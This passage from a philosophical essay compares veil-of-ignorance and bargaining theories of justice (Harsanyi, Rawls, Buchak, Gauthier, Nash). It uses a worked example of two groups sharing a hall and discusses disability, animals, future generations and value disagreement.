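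The weights are meant to come from a principle about taking risks for other people. *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Stefánsson 2019) describes Buchak's example of a stranger who needs one of two medical treatments, one riskier than the other. If we don't know how the stranger feels about risk, it seems right to choose the safer treatment when the two are otherwise about equally good. Buchak generalises this into a rule that we should choose for others with the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable.

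A lot depends on what counts as reasonable. If the chooser gives the worse position a weight of 0.6, A gets 86 per cent of the hours. With a weight of two-thirds, A gets 75 per cent, and above about 0.76, A gets 39 per cent, the same as under maximin. So even people who accept Buchak's whole argument could disagree about most of the range between Harsanyi and Rawls.

Her rule can also go against what everyone wants. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that her method sometimes recommends choices that violate the unanimous preferences of rational people. Suppose Ann can have 6 for certain or toss a coin for 0 or 20, while Bob can have 56 for certain or toss a coin for 50 or 70. If both use *r*(*p*) = *p*², Ann values her coin toss at 5 and Bob values his at 55, so both prefer the certain amounts. Someone behind the veil who must choose the same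 option for both faces four equally likely results if he chooses the tosses: 0, 20, 50 and 70. He values them at

0 + (9/16 × 20) + (4/16 × 30) + (1/16 × 20) = 20

He values the certain amounts at only 6 + ¼ × 50 = 18.5. He therefore makes both of them gamble, although neither wants to. The extra risk looks smaller to him than to either of them because much of the inequality between them remains whatever he does.

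Weithman objects to the equal chances themselves in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025). To compare principles for a whole society, Buchak's parties need to know how many people would be in each class under each principle. If 60 per cent would be in the upper class, each party has a 60 per cent chance of belonging to it. Weithman doubts that they could know this. To predict the classes under average utilitarianism, for example, they would have to know what wages would attract enough firefighters and teachers. That depends on how people value leisure, how much they envy one another and how well labour markets work.

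Harsanyi's chooser has a good answer to this. The principle of average utility selects the arrangement with the best expectation for him in whatever society he turns out to live in, so he can choose it without predicting the classes. Buchak's chooser can't rely on this argument so easily, because combining risks can change how she ranks them, as Ann and Bob's case illustrates. The best rule for each society taken separately may therefore not be best for someone who doesn't know which society is hers.

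Buchak argued in 2023 that the parties should be allowed to know the sizes of social classes if anyone could discover them, since this information wouldn't tempt anyone to favour himself. Weithman replies that the veil has to do more than prevent bias. Class sizes depend on a society's culture, technology and distribution of power, some of which may be unjust. If the parties choose a principle because of these facts, people can't use that principle to criticise those facts. He accepts that Buchak's method may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources. His argument gives Rawls a principled reason to exclude the information, but that reason rests on an ideal of what basic principles should do, not on a requirement of rational choice.

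### When the chances are unknown

Harsanyi and Buchak assume the parties know their exact chances, while Rawls assumes they know nothing about them. Stefánsson considers the case in between, where the parties have some idea of their chances but are unsure.

A person chooses one of two coins and wins $10 if it lands heads. They know that the first coin is fair and that the second has either two heads or two tails, but not which. Many people prefer to bet on the first, even though they have no more reason to expect heads from one than from the other. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. It undermines Harsanyi's election example, because some people would prefer a bet on a fair coin both to a bet that the candidate wins and to a bet that she loses. No single probability of her winning explains this, since winning and losing would both have to be less likely than one half. Harsanyi would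 call such people irrational, but philosophers disagree about whether they are.

Stefánsson treats this attitude as a kind of caution about risk, so Buchak's argument for caution should support it too. Anyone who prefers the fair coin must think that the value of an outcome depends partly on the chances that led to it. If winning $10 were equally good whatever the chance of winning was, the two bets would have the same value, because each would be worth half the value of $10.

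Behind the veil, a person's chance of occupying a position corresponds to the proportion of people who occupy it. The value of one person's being well off can then depend on how many others are well off. In Stefánsson's example, a well-off person adds more value to a society in which everyone is well off than to one in which only half the people are. This view is egalitarian because equality of welfare matters in itself. Utilitarianism and the usual kind of prioritarianism rule out such dependence, since under both, each person's welfare counts independently of everyone else's.

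The step from chances to proportions is easy to question. A self-interested person who dislikes unknown odds need not care how other people fare, and the conclusion gives moral importance to their welfare only because the formal model uses the same numbers for chances and proportions. Stefánsson acknowledges that readers could draw the opposite lesson, that parties behind the veil should not be averse to ambiguity, or conclude that the whole argument is "so sensitive to subtle modelling choices" that it can't settle the debate.

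A simpler model of ambiguity aversion can produce each of the rival answers for the hall, depending on the range of chances the chooser considers. Suppose he thinks his chance of being A lies between one-quarter and three-quarters, and judges each division by the chance in that range that makes it look worst. He then always gives the worse position a weight of 0.75, and so agrees with Buchak's chooser on 44 per cent for A. If he narrows the range to exactly one half, he agrees with Harsanyi, and if he widens it to run from 0 to 1, he follows maximin.

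### Would the parties reject the difference principle anyway?

Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, grants Rawls that the parties have no idea how likely they are to be any particular person. He argues that they would still reject the difference principle, because it can make everyone's prospects worse. In his first case, Alice and Bob's society can adopt a risky structure or a safe one, and the two chance events are equally likely:

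| | First event | Second event | Each person's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky structure | Alice 5, Bob 1 | Alice 1, Bob 5 | 3 |
| Safe structure | 2 each | 2 each | 2 |

The difference principle, applied to final outcomes, selects the safe structure, because someone ends up with 1 under the risky one whatever happens. But both Alice and Bob expect more from the risky structure, so a party behind the veil can see that the principle is against his interests here without knowing his chance of being Alice.

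Rawls can answer this case because he usually applies the principle to people's expectations, and the lowest expectation is 3 under the risky structure and 2 under the safe one. Gustafsson therefore adds a second stage. Society can settle for 4 each or take a gamble with two equally likely outcomes: 9 for Alice and 1 for Bob, or 1 for Alice and 9 for Bob. If it gambles, it can then keep the result or switch to 3 each.

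At the start, taking the chance and keeping the result gives each person an expectation of 5, so the difference principle favours it over 4 each. But once the outcome is settled, one person has only 1, and the same principle favours switching to 3 each. Everyone ends up with 3 when they could have had 4. If they foresee the switch, they take 4 each at the start, which is less than the 5 each could expect if they could commit to keeping the result.

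The principle would avoid the problem if it always judged plans from the starting point, but Gustafsson argues that the parties cannot pick that point. Societies have no exact beginning, generations overlap, and Rawls wanted the original position to yield the same principles whenever anyone adopts its point of view.

Rawls could answer that the plan is the kind of gamble that people can't promise to go through with. The person who ends up with 1 has to accept it although 3 is available, which puts a heavy strain on her commitment. This answer works for large losses, but Gustafsson notes that the losses can be as small as we like. Even for a fairly cautious person, an equal chance of $2,000 or $1,000 is better than $1,001 for certain, and the loser is only a dollar worse off, which few people would find hard to accept.

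A different reply is that a principle can fail in an unusual case and still be the best one available. Gustafsson points out that the parties would prefer a principle that was identical except that it avoided this failure. Such a principle may not be on Rawls's short list, but Rawls would need a reason to leave it off.

Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, defend Rawls in two ways. First, they argue that Gustafsson begs the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming that a group should choose as a rational individual would. This assumption is strong even though he relies only on cases in which everyone's expectation improves, and so never weighs one person's gain against another's loss. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that if a society ranks gambles by expected utility, and always agrees with its members when they are unanimous,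 it must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of their utilities. Someone who rejects utilitarianism therefore has a reason to ask whether a group should always choose an option because it improves everyone's expectation.

Their second argument is that Gustafsson's cases leave out the fairness built into the original position. On their reading, Rawls designed the original position so that impartiality takes priority over rational self-interest, and the difference principle does follow once we model that position correctly. This reading may well be closer to Rawls's later view than the idea of a prudent chooser protecting himself. But if fairness can take priority over what every party rationally wants, the parties' self-interest no longer explains why they accept the principle. The argument then depends on whether fairness requires the principle, which Harsanyi and Buchak dispute.

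The difference principle is also hard to derive from choice behind a veil when it is applied to people's expectations. Suppose one policy gives Alice 1 and Bob 0 for certain, while another tosses a coin to decide who gets the 1. This version of the principle prefers the coin toss, which gives each of them an expectation of one half. But to someone who knows neither who he is nor how the coin will land, the policies look the same, because each has two ways of giving him 1 and two of giving him 0. *Original position arguments* proves more generally that if we combine both kinds of ignorance in a single list of possibilities, no ordinary rule of individual choice can support this version of the difference principle. The parties could keep the two kinds apart, but then they need a reason to treat a risk in society differently from their ignorance of who they are.

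### Can Rawls narrow the answers down?

The table gives A's share of the hall under five of the rules, for two ways of writing the same preferences:

| Rule behind the veil | A's share if its utility is 2*x* | A's share if its utility is *x*/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 94% | 0% |
| Smallest maximum regret | 75% | 27% |
| Highest geometric mean | 67% | 67% |
| Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 | 44% | 31% |
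| Maximin | 39% | 96% |

The veil removes the influence of threats, but one chooser can stand in for many bargainers only if they all use the same rule. If one party wants the highest average and another wants maximin, the first will propose 94 per cent and the second 39 per cent, and they will have to bargain again. Rawls prevents this by hiding the parties' attitudes to risk from them, so the theorist has to decide how they will choose. The economist Kenneth Arrow raised a further doubt in 1973, suggesting that people with different life experiences may never be able to have the same information.

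Rawls can deal with the choice of scale most easily, because he measures advantage by primary goods. That measure relies on a moral view of what citizens need, but it doesn't assume the difference principle, since a society that used it could maximise average income instead.

The decision rule is harder to settle. Rawls supported maximin partly by supposing that the parties care little about gains above a satisfactory minimum and could hardly accept anything below it. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* objects that such parties would take the minimum whatever the probabilities, so their choice doesn't depend on maximin or uncertainty. They also have no reason to want the minimum as high as possible. A principle that first raised the minimum to a satisfactory level and then maximised the average would protect them just as well. Even in a society too poor to reach that level, it would do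 as much for the worst-off as the difference principle. But if the parties do care about gains above the satisfactory level, maximin leaves out something they want.

The answer therefore also depends on whether such a principle is on the list of options. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* calls the dispute between maximin and utilitarianism a standoff. The case for maximin is not compelling, but Rawls showed that the sum of utilities is only one of many things a society might maximise.

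Rawls can still use moral premises, since contractualism doesn't rule them out. The premise that nobody should tailor principles to his own position doesn't mention the worst-off, and people can accept it before they know which principles it supports. Ideals of freedom and equality may also justify hiding class sizes from the parties, as Weithman argues, or protecting basic liberties from being traded for income. None of these premises determines whether the worse-off position should get 60, 75 or 100 per cent of the weight. To get the difference principle, Rawls needs to add that any loss to the least advantaged outweighs any gain to people who are better off, and someone who already accepts that has little need for the veil.

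## Bargaining power, starting points and people with nothing to offer

Suppose group B finds a church room that it can use whenever the hall is locked. The room is worth 0.5 to B, as much as a quarter of the hours in the hall. A still has nowhere else to go, so A's fallback is 0 and B's is 0.5. The hall, the hours and both groups' preferences are the same as before.

The Nash solution now maximises 2*x*(√(1 − *x*) − 0.5). If we write *s* for √(1 − *x*), the derivative is zero when 3*s*² − *s* − 1 = 0, which gives *s* ≈ 0.768 and *x* ≈ 0.411. Under Gauthier's rule, B starts from 0.5, so A can claim at most three-quarters of the hours. A's relative concession is then 1 − 4*x*/3 and B's is 2 − 2√(1 − *x*), which are equal at *x* ≈ 0.406.

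| Rule | A's share when B's fallback is 0 | A's share when B's fallback is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 66.7% | 41.1% |
| Gauthier's rule | 61.8% | 40.6% |
| Highest average, behind a veil | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Maximin over utility, behind a veil | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Group A loses more than a third of its hours under Gauthier's rule, and nearly two-fifths under Nash's, because of a room that group B stops using once the groups agree.

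Behind the veil, the room makes no difference, because the chooser looks only at the utility each group ends up with. If he instead counted only what each group gains over its fallback, maximin would reduce A's share from 39 to about 20 per cent. The veil stops B from using the room as a threat, but the theorist still has to decide whether having the room gives B a claim to more of the hall.

### Threat advantage

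Rawls discussed Braithwaite's example of two musicians, Matthew and Luke, who must divide up the evenings for playing. Matthew plays the trumpet and would rather both of them play at once than neither. Luke plays the piano and would rather neither play than both. A breakdown in talks therefore hurts Luke more, and Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew about three evenings in every five. Rawls objected that Matthew gets the extra evenings only because he minds the noise less, and that this has nothing to do with fairness.

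In his later work, as Otsuka notes, Rawls added that bargaining advantages build up over time in any society, through luck and inherited wealth among other things. An agreement that improves on the present situation for everyone can then carry old injustices forward. Rawls therefore measured mutual advantage from an equal division rather than from what people already have.

Levine, Chater and colleagues give a more familiar case in *Resource-rational contractualism*, a theory of how people make moral judgments. A worker accepts very low pay and poor conditions because she has no better option. Both she and her employer gain, and the Nash solution predicts that the terms will favour the employer. Many people still think the arrangement is wrong, although others think her agreement makes it acceptable.

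The political philosopher Brian Barry described the general contrast in *Theories of Justice* (1989). In theories of justice as mutual advantage, just terms are those that self-interested people would accept given what each could get without them, so the stronger party can expect more. In theories of justice as impartiality, which Barry favoured, just terms are those that people could accept without using their bargaining strength. He also doubted that anyone could apply the first kind of theory to a whole society. In a passage that Lehning (1990) quotes in *Right constraints?*, a critique of Gauthier, Barry asks how we could find out how each person would fare without any social cooperation. For example, nobody knows how well a tax lawyer would live without taxes, courts or clients, whereas B does know what the church room is worth to it.

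### Why should the stronger party comply?

Contractarians reply that some people have no reason to follow a principle that ignores their real alternatives. The rule with the highest average leaves B with a utility of 0.25, half of what it could have in the church. Even if B would have chosen this rule without knowing which group it was, it does know, and it can go to the church instead.

In his 1988 reply to his critics, *Morality, Rational Choice, and Semantic Representation*, Gauthier pointed out that Rawls had by then rejected the idea that his theory of justice was part of the theory of rational choice. People who already care about fairness may follow Rawls's principles for that reason, but a contractarian also wants to convince people who don't.

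This argument doesn't show that principles must reflect bargaining power exactly. Maximin gives B a utility of 0.78, well above its fallback. B is better off than it would be in the church under any division that gives A less than 75 per cent of the hours, so it has some reason to comply with any such division. To show that B should hold out for 59 per cent, the contractarian needs a complete theory of rational bargaining, which is hard to supply when there are rival solutions.

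Gauthier also objected on moral grounds. According to Lehning, Gauthier thought the difference principle gives less talented people a free ride, because it makes others use their abilities to raise the minimum. A person's talents determine what she could get alone, and Gauthier asks how a principle that ignored this could be impartial. Lehning answers that Rawls does let talented people earn more when this benefits everyone, and that talents are productive only within a society.

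Lehning reports that the philosopher G. A. Cohen made the second point using the example of the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. In a world of isolated people, nobody would watch Gretzky play, and he would live by picking fruit like anyone else. So what he could get alone doesn't justify a star's income. To justify it, Gauthier would have to appeal to what Gretzky contributes to society, which depends on rinks, teams and crowds.

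### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier does not accept every fallback either. He thinks a fair procedure leads to an impartial result only if it starts from an impartial position, so he limits what the parties may bring to the bargain. He adapted this limit, which he calls the Lockean proviso, from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke. It prohibits people from bettering their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's, but it lets them worsen another's situation to avoid worsening their own.

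Gauthier decides whether I have worsened your situation by comparing it with what you could have expected if I had been absent. If you fall into a river and I walk past, I have failed to help you, but the proviso doesn't forbid this because you are no worse off than if I had never come along. It does forbid me from pushing you in, because that would make you worse off.

B's church room satisfies the proviso if B found it without harming A. Suppose instead that B has no room but can drum outside A's other rehearsals, without making itself worse off, until A agrees to B's terms. If the drumming lowers A's fallback from 0 to −1, the Nash solution gives A 50 per cent of the hours instead of 67, and Gauthier's formula gives A 53 per cent instead of 62. The proviso removes B's advantage by resetting A's initial position to 0.

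The proviso also creates rights before any agreement. Each person has a right to her own body and abilities, because nobody else could use them if she were absent. Someone who damages another person's property owes compensation for the loss, but not a share of any profit. A person may fence off common land if everyone else remains at least as well off as before. These rights can leave people very unequal. Gauthier accepts this because he wants to rule out taking advantage of others, and he doesn't think inequality alone shows that anyone has done so.

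In *Bargaining for Justice*, Hardin (1988) calls Gauthier's account a partial theory of distributive justice because it covers only the gains from joint endeavours. Suppose one person starts with 90, another with 10, and working together would produce 100 more. If each values every unit equally, Gauthier's rule divides the gain evenly, so they finish with 140 and 60, still 80 apart. In *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers*, Braybrooke (1982) had already asked whether the inequalities that such a bargain fixes in place are acceptable.

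### Would rational parties accept the proviso?

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier argues that people will willingly keep an agreement only if neither side reached its starting point by force, so even self-interested people have a reason to rule out such starting points. He imagines masters who offer to free their slaves in return for voluntary service. Both sides seem to gain, since the masters no longer have to pay for guards and the slaves are no longer whipped. But once the masters give up force, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, because they agreed to serve only to escape it.

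The story works because the masters can't easily go back to using force. If they could, the former slaves would have the same reason to serve as before. Likewise, A can refuse to keep any bargain that B obtained by drumming, and B can refuse to stop drumming until A gives in. Under the Nash solution, B gets half the hours without the proviso and a third with it, so B loses by accepting it. Utility maximisation alone doesn't determine which of them will back down. Self-interest supports the proviso best among people of roughly equal strength who expect to deal with one another again.

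Lehning objects that the proviso is a substantive moral norm that nobody in the theory agrees to. Gauthier openly acknowledges that rights are the starting point for agreement and not its outcome, but this makes "morals by agreement" an odd name for the theory. Lehning suggests adding an earlier agreement in which the parties would define their rights. That would make the theory more consistently contractarian, but the earlier agreement would need its own fallback, which would raise the same question.

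Gauthier also defends the proviso from an impartial standpoint, which makes his theory look more like Rawls's. He imagines an ideal actor who doesn't know which person she is but knows that she has some particular set of talents. He thinks she would forbid anyone to gain by worsening another's position and would let people's talents affect their shares. She may well want the prohibition, but it is less clear why she would want talents to count, since she could turn out to have few of them. Lehning thinks that both of Gauthier's arguments for the proviso assume what they are meant to prove.

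Lehning finds another unexplained choice in the bargain itself, where people keep their unequal talents but all negotiate equally well. Gauthier told Lehning that he distinguishes productive abilities from bargaining skills. Many people would agree that a good farmer deserves to benefit from her skill more than a good haggler deserves to benefit from his, but that is a moral judgment.

The rule about land has a similar problem. Gauthier compares the first person to claim a field to the winner of a race, who does not take advantage of the other runners. He concedes that if all goods were in fixed supply, each person should take only an equal share. Lehning replies that land is generally in fixed supply, so Gauthier, by his own reasoning, should have given everyone an equal share of natural resources at the start.

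Even a strictly observed proviso allows some harsh bargains. In *Bargaining, Justice, and Justification*, Fishkin (1988) imagines two people who take turns giving dinner parties at which the other can extort money from an unsuspecting third guest without violating the proviso. In the simpler river example, the drowning man's initial position is death, and a passer-by who can easily throw him a rope hasn't worsened it. Suppose that surviving with no savings is worth 0.9 to him and surviving with all of them is worth 1, and that she wants as much of the money as she can get. If he pays a fraction *f* of his savings, his relative concession is 0.1*f* and hers is 1 − *f*. These are equal at *f* ≈ 0.91, so Gauthier's rule lets her charge about 91 per cent of his savings, while the Nash solution would give her all of them.

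Gauthier could reply that people would agree on a rule about rescues before anyone fell in. Since most people might need a rope one day and could easily throw one, they would probably agree to help without asking for anything in return. This is a good answer for dangers that everyone shares, but it is much weaker when people already know who will need help and who will never be able to give any.

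### Who takes part in the agreement

Gauthier requires only that people not take advantage of other "co-operators", so even the proviso doesn't protect someone with nothing to offer. Suppose a third group, C, would like to use the hall and values hours as B originally did. Its members can't help to run the hall or pay for it, and A and B don't need their consent. If A and B bargain without them, C gets no hours. But if we count C as a party with a fallback of 0, the Nash solution gives A half the hours and B and C a quarter each. The Nash solution can therefore give a large share to a party that contributes nothing, but it doesn't determine who counts as a party.

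A veil of ignorance does not settle this question either. If the chooser might turn out to be in C, he gives C about 35 per cent of the hours using maximin over utility, or about 6 per cent if he wants the highest average. He gives C none if he knows that he belongs to A or B.

Hume wrote that if we lived among rational creatures too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not apply. Gauthier likewise placed animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities outside a morality based on mutual benefit. He thought self-interested parties have no reason to accept constraints for their sake, though he did not deny that people might care about them.

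People can also be left out because others have made them powerless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Mills and Carole Pateman interpret the social contract as a set of historical agreements that established white supremacy and male dominance. In the hall, A and B could profit by agreeing to keep C too poor to contribute. A theory that counts only people with something to offer would then give C no protection.

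Psychologists and philosophers have recently debated whether bargaining can explain how people actually think about such cases. Levine and colleagues propose that many moral judgments are quick approximations of what people would agree to if they had time to bargain. They admit that parents' sense of duty to an infant, who has almost no bargaining power, probably has another source. They suggest people may treat strangers well because they apply a familiar rule too widely or want a good reputation.

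Lloyd (2026), in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, replies that Levine and colleagues understate how many ordinary judgments their theory can't easily explain, including judgments about animals and future generations. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that explaining judgments about unequal interactions requires standards of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest. Levine and colleagues' response, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), accepts that the commentaries help clarify the theory's limitations. These disputes concern what people believe, so a contractarian could accept Lloyd's point and still think that ordinary beliefs about animals have no rational basis, but he would then have to reject convictions that many people hold firmly.

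### Severe disability

A contractarian can justify some support for disabled people as insurance. Anyone might have an accident, so people who can work today have a reason to pay into a scheme that will support them if they no longer can. But insurers don't cover a loss that has already happened, and someone with a severe disability from birth was never able to join. Her parents may insist on support for her as a condition of their own cooperation. Her protection then depends on having parents who care about her and whose cooperation other people need.

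Rawls assumed that all citizens can cooperate throughout their lives, and left severe disability for later. In *Contractarianism and cooperation*, Stark identifies a tension in his theory. Rawls bases people's claims to justice on their personhood, which disabled people clearly share, but he also adopts Hume's idea that justice applies only among people of roughly equal ability, which seems to exclude people who depend on others.

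To include people with nothing to offer, we can drop Hume's condition and hide from the parties whether they will ever be able to work. The parties would then need a different measure of advantage. An average income looks adequate if we count only primary goods, but it may leave a person who needs constant care much worse off than her neighbours.

Once the measure includes health and abilities, though, Rawls can no longer avoid Harsanyi's objection that maximin puts the worst-off patient first, however little the treatment would help. This gives anyone who includes severely disabled people behind the veil a new reason to prefer a less extreme rule, such as Buchak's.

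### Animals

A hen cannot make or keep an agreement, so self-interested bargainers will protect her only if some of them care about hens or profit from treating them well. Some contractualists exclude her too. Peter Carruthers argued that contractualism is the best moral theory and that animals therefore have no moral standing. Christie, in *Oversight in the Cannon*, replies that contractualism does worse than the rights and utilitarian theories Carruthers compared it with. Rawls thought that cruelty to animals is wrong but that we do not owe them strict justice.

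Animal Ethics, an advocacy organisation, argues that contract theories can support moral consideration for animals. A Rawlsian can do this by hiding from the parties which species they belong to. Nobody earns being born human, just as nobody earns a talent for mathematics. The parties must be able to reason while they choose, but they needn't assume they will be able to reason in the life they are choosing for, since they already choose for infants.

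This veil requires larger changes than the one that hides disability. A hen has no use for the vote or an income, so the parties must compare the welfare of different species directly. If they have an equal chance of being any creature that can suffer, they are much more likely to be a farmed chicken or a fish than a person, and average welfare will depend mostly on animals. Some people will welcome that conclusion, and others will reject the method because of it. Contractarians can also object that the method doesn't establish that animals matter, because the theorist assumed that they do when deciding which creatures the parties might turn out to be.

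### Future generations

People who will live in 300 years can't reward or punish anyone alive today. Gauthier answers that generations overlap. Older people need the cooperation of younger ones, who will later need the cooperation of people younger still, so a continuous chain of bargains connects us to the distant future. This gives each generation a reason to maintain schools, pensions and roads, but less reason to avoid causing delayed harm. If we bury waste in a container that will leak in 200 years, our children lose nothing and have no reason to demand compensation. The same is true of every later generation until the container leaks, and by then we will be long dead.

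The veil can cover such cases, but Rawls's original version does so awkwardly, because his parties are contemporaries and need a special condition to make them save anything for their successors. A wider veil would bring together people from every generation, so a chooser who might be alive when the waste leaks would have an ordinary self-interested reason to forbid it.

But the principles he chooses also affect who will exist. Suppose one policy leads to a million people with a utility of 10 each, and another leads to ten million people with a utility of 8 each. A chooser who is certain to exist prefers the first. If he instead has an equal chance of being any of ten million possible people, and counts never existing as 0, his expected utility is 1 under the first policy and 8 under the second. Rawls refused to include everyone who could ever live in the original position, because he thought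 this would stretch the imagination too far for it to remain a useful guide. A theorist who wants the veil to cover population policy therefore has to decide first whether possible people count.

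## When the parties disagree about values as well as interests

So far groups A and B have disagreed only about who gets more hours. Suppose A wants its hours for gambling nights, and B thinks gambling is wrong. B would object even if it had all the hours it could use. This conflict is harder to settle, because B may deny that extra hours could make up for the gambling. It may also deny that A's enjoyment counts in favour of anything.

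A bargaining theorist can still include the objection in B's utility function. Suppose B's utility changes from √(1 − *x*) to √(1 − *x*) − *x*, so that B loses something for every hour A spends gambling. Nobody gambles in a locked hall, so both groups still have a fallback of 0. The Nash solution maximises 2*x*(√(1 − *x*) − *x*), which is highest at *x* ≈ 0.32, so A's share falls from 67 to 32 per cent. If B minds twice as much, so that its utility is √(1 − *x*) − 2*x*, A gets only 20 per cent.

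A can fairly complain that the less tolerant B is, the more hours B gets. The theorist could respond by counting only what each group wants for itself. A's share then goes back to 67 per cent, but the agreement ignores B's view about gambling. If B would rather keep the hall locked than allow any gambling, every division that lets A gamble leaves B below its fallback, so the groups have nothing to bargain over unless A gives up gambling. Bargaining can thus represent a value that its holder will give up in exchange for something else, but it treats an absolute prohibition only as a refusal to bargain.

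### Impartial people who disagree

A veil of ignorance can't remove a sincere objection to gambling, because impartial people can still disagree about values. The economist Amartya Sen gives an example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Three children each claim a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla spent months making it. The children agree on these facts. A utilitarian would probably give the flute to Anne, an egalitarian to Bob and a libertarian to Carla, and all three could reach these verdicts without having anything to gain.

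A self-interested chooser behind the veil who compares only how good each child's life would be ignores Carla's own reason for claiming the flute, which is that it is hers because she made it. Suppose the children's utilities without the flute are 6 for Anne, 2 for Bob and 6 for Carla, and that having it would add 5, 3 or 4 respectively. Giving it to Anne produces the highest average, while maximin favours Bob. Neither answer changes if Bob made the flute instead and the utilities stay the same. The chooser may still favour a rule that rewards makers, but because more people will then make flutes, not because making a flute entitles someone to it.

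Muldoon and colleagues argue that disagreements about values persist behind the veil of ignorance and change their structure there. They compare formal frameworks for interested and disinterested disagreement, and conclude that consensus models offer a solution for disinterested disagreement.

In an interested disagreement, such as the original one over hours in the hall, each party has a utility function over what it receives, so any concession leaves the party that makes it worse off. In a disinterested disagreement, each party has a judgment about the whole arrangement. For example, two people who don't know which group they belong to may still disagree about how far hours should go to the groups that most need them. Neither expects to get more hours if her view prevails, so there are no personal gains for a bargaining solution to divide. If we assigned each of them a utility for getting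 her way, we would be settling a question about justice by how strongly each wants to win.

Rawls would reply that his parties can't disagree about religion, because none of them knows whether he has one. But the parties then have to use primary goods in place of their values, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so the disagreement becomes one about which goods to list. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that the original position requires primary goods to be neutral but can't make them neutral. For example, a list that includes income but not free time suits someone who wants to build a business better than someone who wants to spend half the week in prayer.

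Following Weithman, a defender of Rawls can reply that the original position needs ideals more demanding than impartiality. But an agreement that depends on those ideals will not persuade someone who rejects them.

### Averaging judgments

In a consensus model, people revise their judgments in light of other people's until they agree. This differs from a compromise, in which they keep their original views but accept an outcome for the sake of peace. The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner developed the best-known version, in which each person weights everyone's judgment by how much she respects it.

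Suppose Dora and Emil, who don't know which group they belong to, are choosing a rule for the hall. They agree that some hours should go by need and the rest by how much work each group has done on the building. Dora thinks 80 per cent should go by need, and Emil thinks 20 per cent. Dora gives her own judgment a weight of 0.8 and Emil's 0.2. Emil gives his own 0.6 and Dora's 0.4. After one round of averaging, Dora's figure is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68, and Emil's is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44. They then average again with the same weights:

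| Round | Dora's figure | Emil's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | 68 | 44 |
| 2 | 63.2 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 61.3 | 57.4 |
| Limit | 60 | 60 |

Let *a* be the weight Dora gives Emil and *b* the weight he gives her. Each round multiplies the gap between them by 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.4, while *b* times Dora's figure plus *a* times Emil's stays the same. They therefore end at

(*b* × 80 + *a* × 20) / (*a* + *b*) = (32 + 4) / 0.6 = 60

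The result depends on how much each respects the other. If Dora reduced the weight she gives Emil from 0.2 to 0.05, they would end at about 73, closer to her original view. Stubbornness has the same effect here as a good fallback in a bargain, even though neither has anything to gain in hours. If one gives the other no weight, only the other's view changes, and if neither gives the other any weight, they never agree.

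Lehrer defended the procedure by arguing that anyone who refuses to average is in effect giving everyone else a weight of zero, which is dogmatic. But Dora can take Emil seriously without assigning his view a numerical weight. She can also stop after one round, because by the second his figure already includes part of hers, and averaging again would mean partly deferring to herself. A weighted geometric average with the same weights would lead them to about 50 per cent instead of 60, and respect for each other gives them no reason to choose one average over the other.

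If the parties were estimating a fact, such as how many people will use the hall, they could base the weights on past accuracy, but nobody has an agreed record of accuracy about justice. However, if there is no fact about what is just, averaging can't make the parties' views less accurate, so the method may suit values better than facts.

Averaging the parties' views works best when they differ in degree, as Dora and Emil do. It is much less suitable for the dispute about gambling. If B thinks that none of the hours may go to gambling and A thinks that any number may, B has no reason to adopt an average of the two views, because B regards gambling as wrong and does not merely prefer a low number of hours.

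### When the parties learn from one another

Averaging is only one way to learn from other people's opinions. The standard theory of rational belief requires people to update by Bayes' rule, which specifies how much evidence should change a probability. Schaefer (2020), in *Rationality, uncertainty, and unanimity*, adds this requirement to three assumptions that contractarians usually accept: the parties maximise expected utility, they are uncertain about how social arrangements will work, and a principle must be acceptable to all of them. Using a formal model, Schaefer concludes that contractarian justification fails when all four are combined, and that a contractarian who wants to avoid this conclusion must say which assumption to give up.

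Research on juries suggests one way learning can weaken unanimity. Suppose three parties must all accept a rule that is equally likely to be good or bad for everyone. Each has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time, and one party's evidence is unfavourable. Her veto matters only if the other two accept. If they accept only when their own evidence is favourable, their acceptance means that there are two favourable pieces of evidence against her unfavourable one. Hers cancels one of theirs, which leaves a 70 per cent chance that the rule is good, so she should accept it despite her own evidence. The other two can reason in the same way, so a unanimous vote no longer shows that everyone had evidence for the rule. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer found in 1998 that requiring unanimity can make strategic jurors more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

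The parties could share their evidence before voting, though people with conflicting interests may have reason to misreport it. The difficulty is most serious for theorists who treat agreement as evidence that a principle is good. It also concerns beliefs about how a principle would work more than disagreements about values. Learning that A accepts gambling gives B no evidence about whether gambling is wrong, unless B already trusts A's moral judgment. But many disputes involve both. For example, people who disagree about welfare payments often disagree about both what they owe the poor and what the payments would do.

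### Overlapping consensus

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls accepted that citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and morality. They may disagree even when they all reason carefully, because the evidence is complex and their experiences differ. Rawls had previously expected the citizens of a just society to share a broadly similar moral outlook, but he came to think this was unrealistic.

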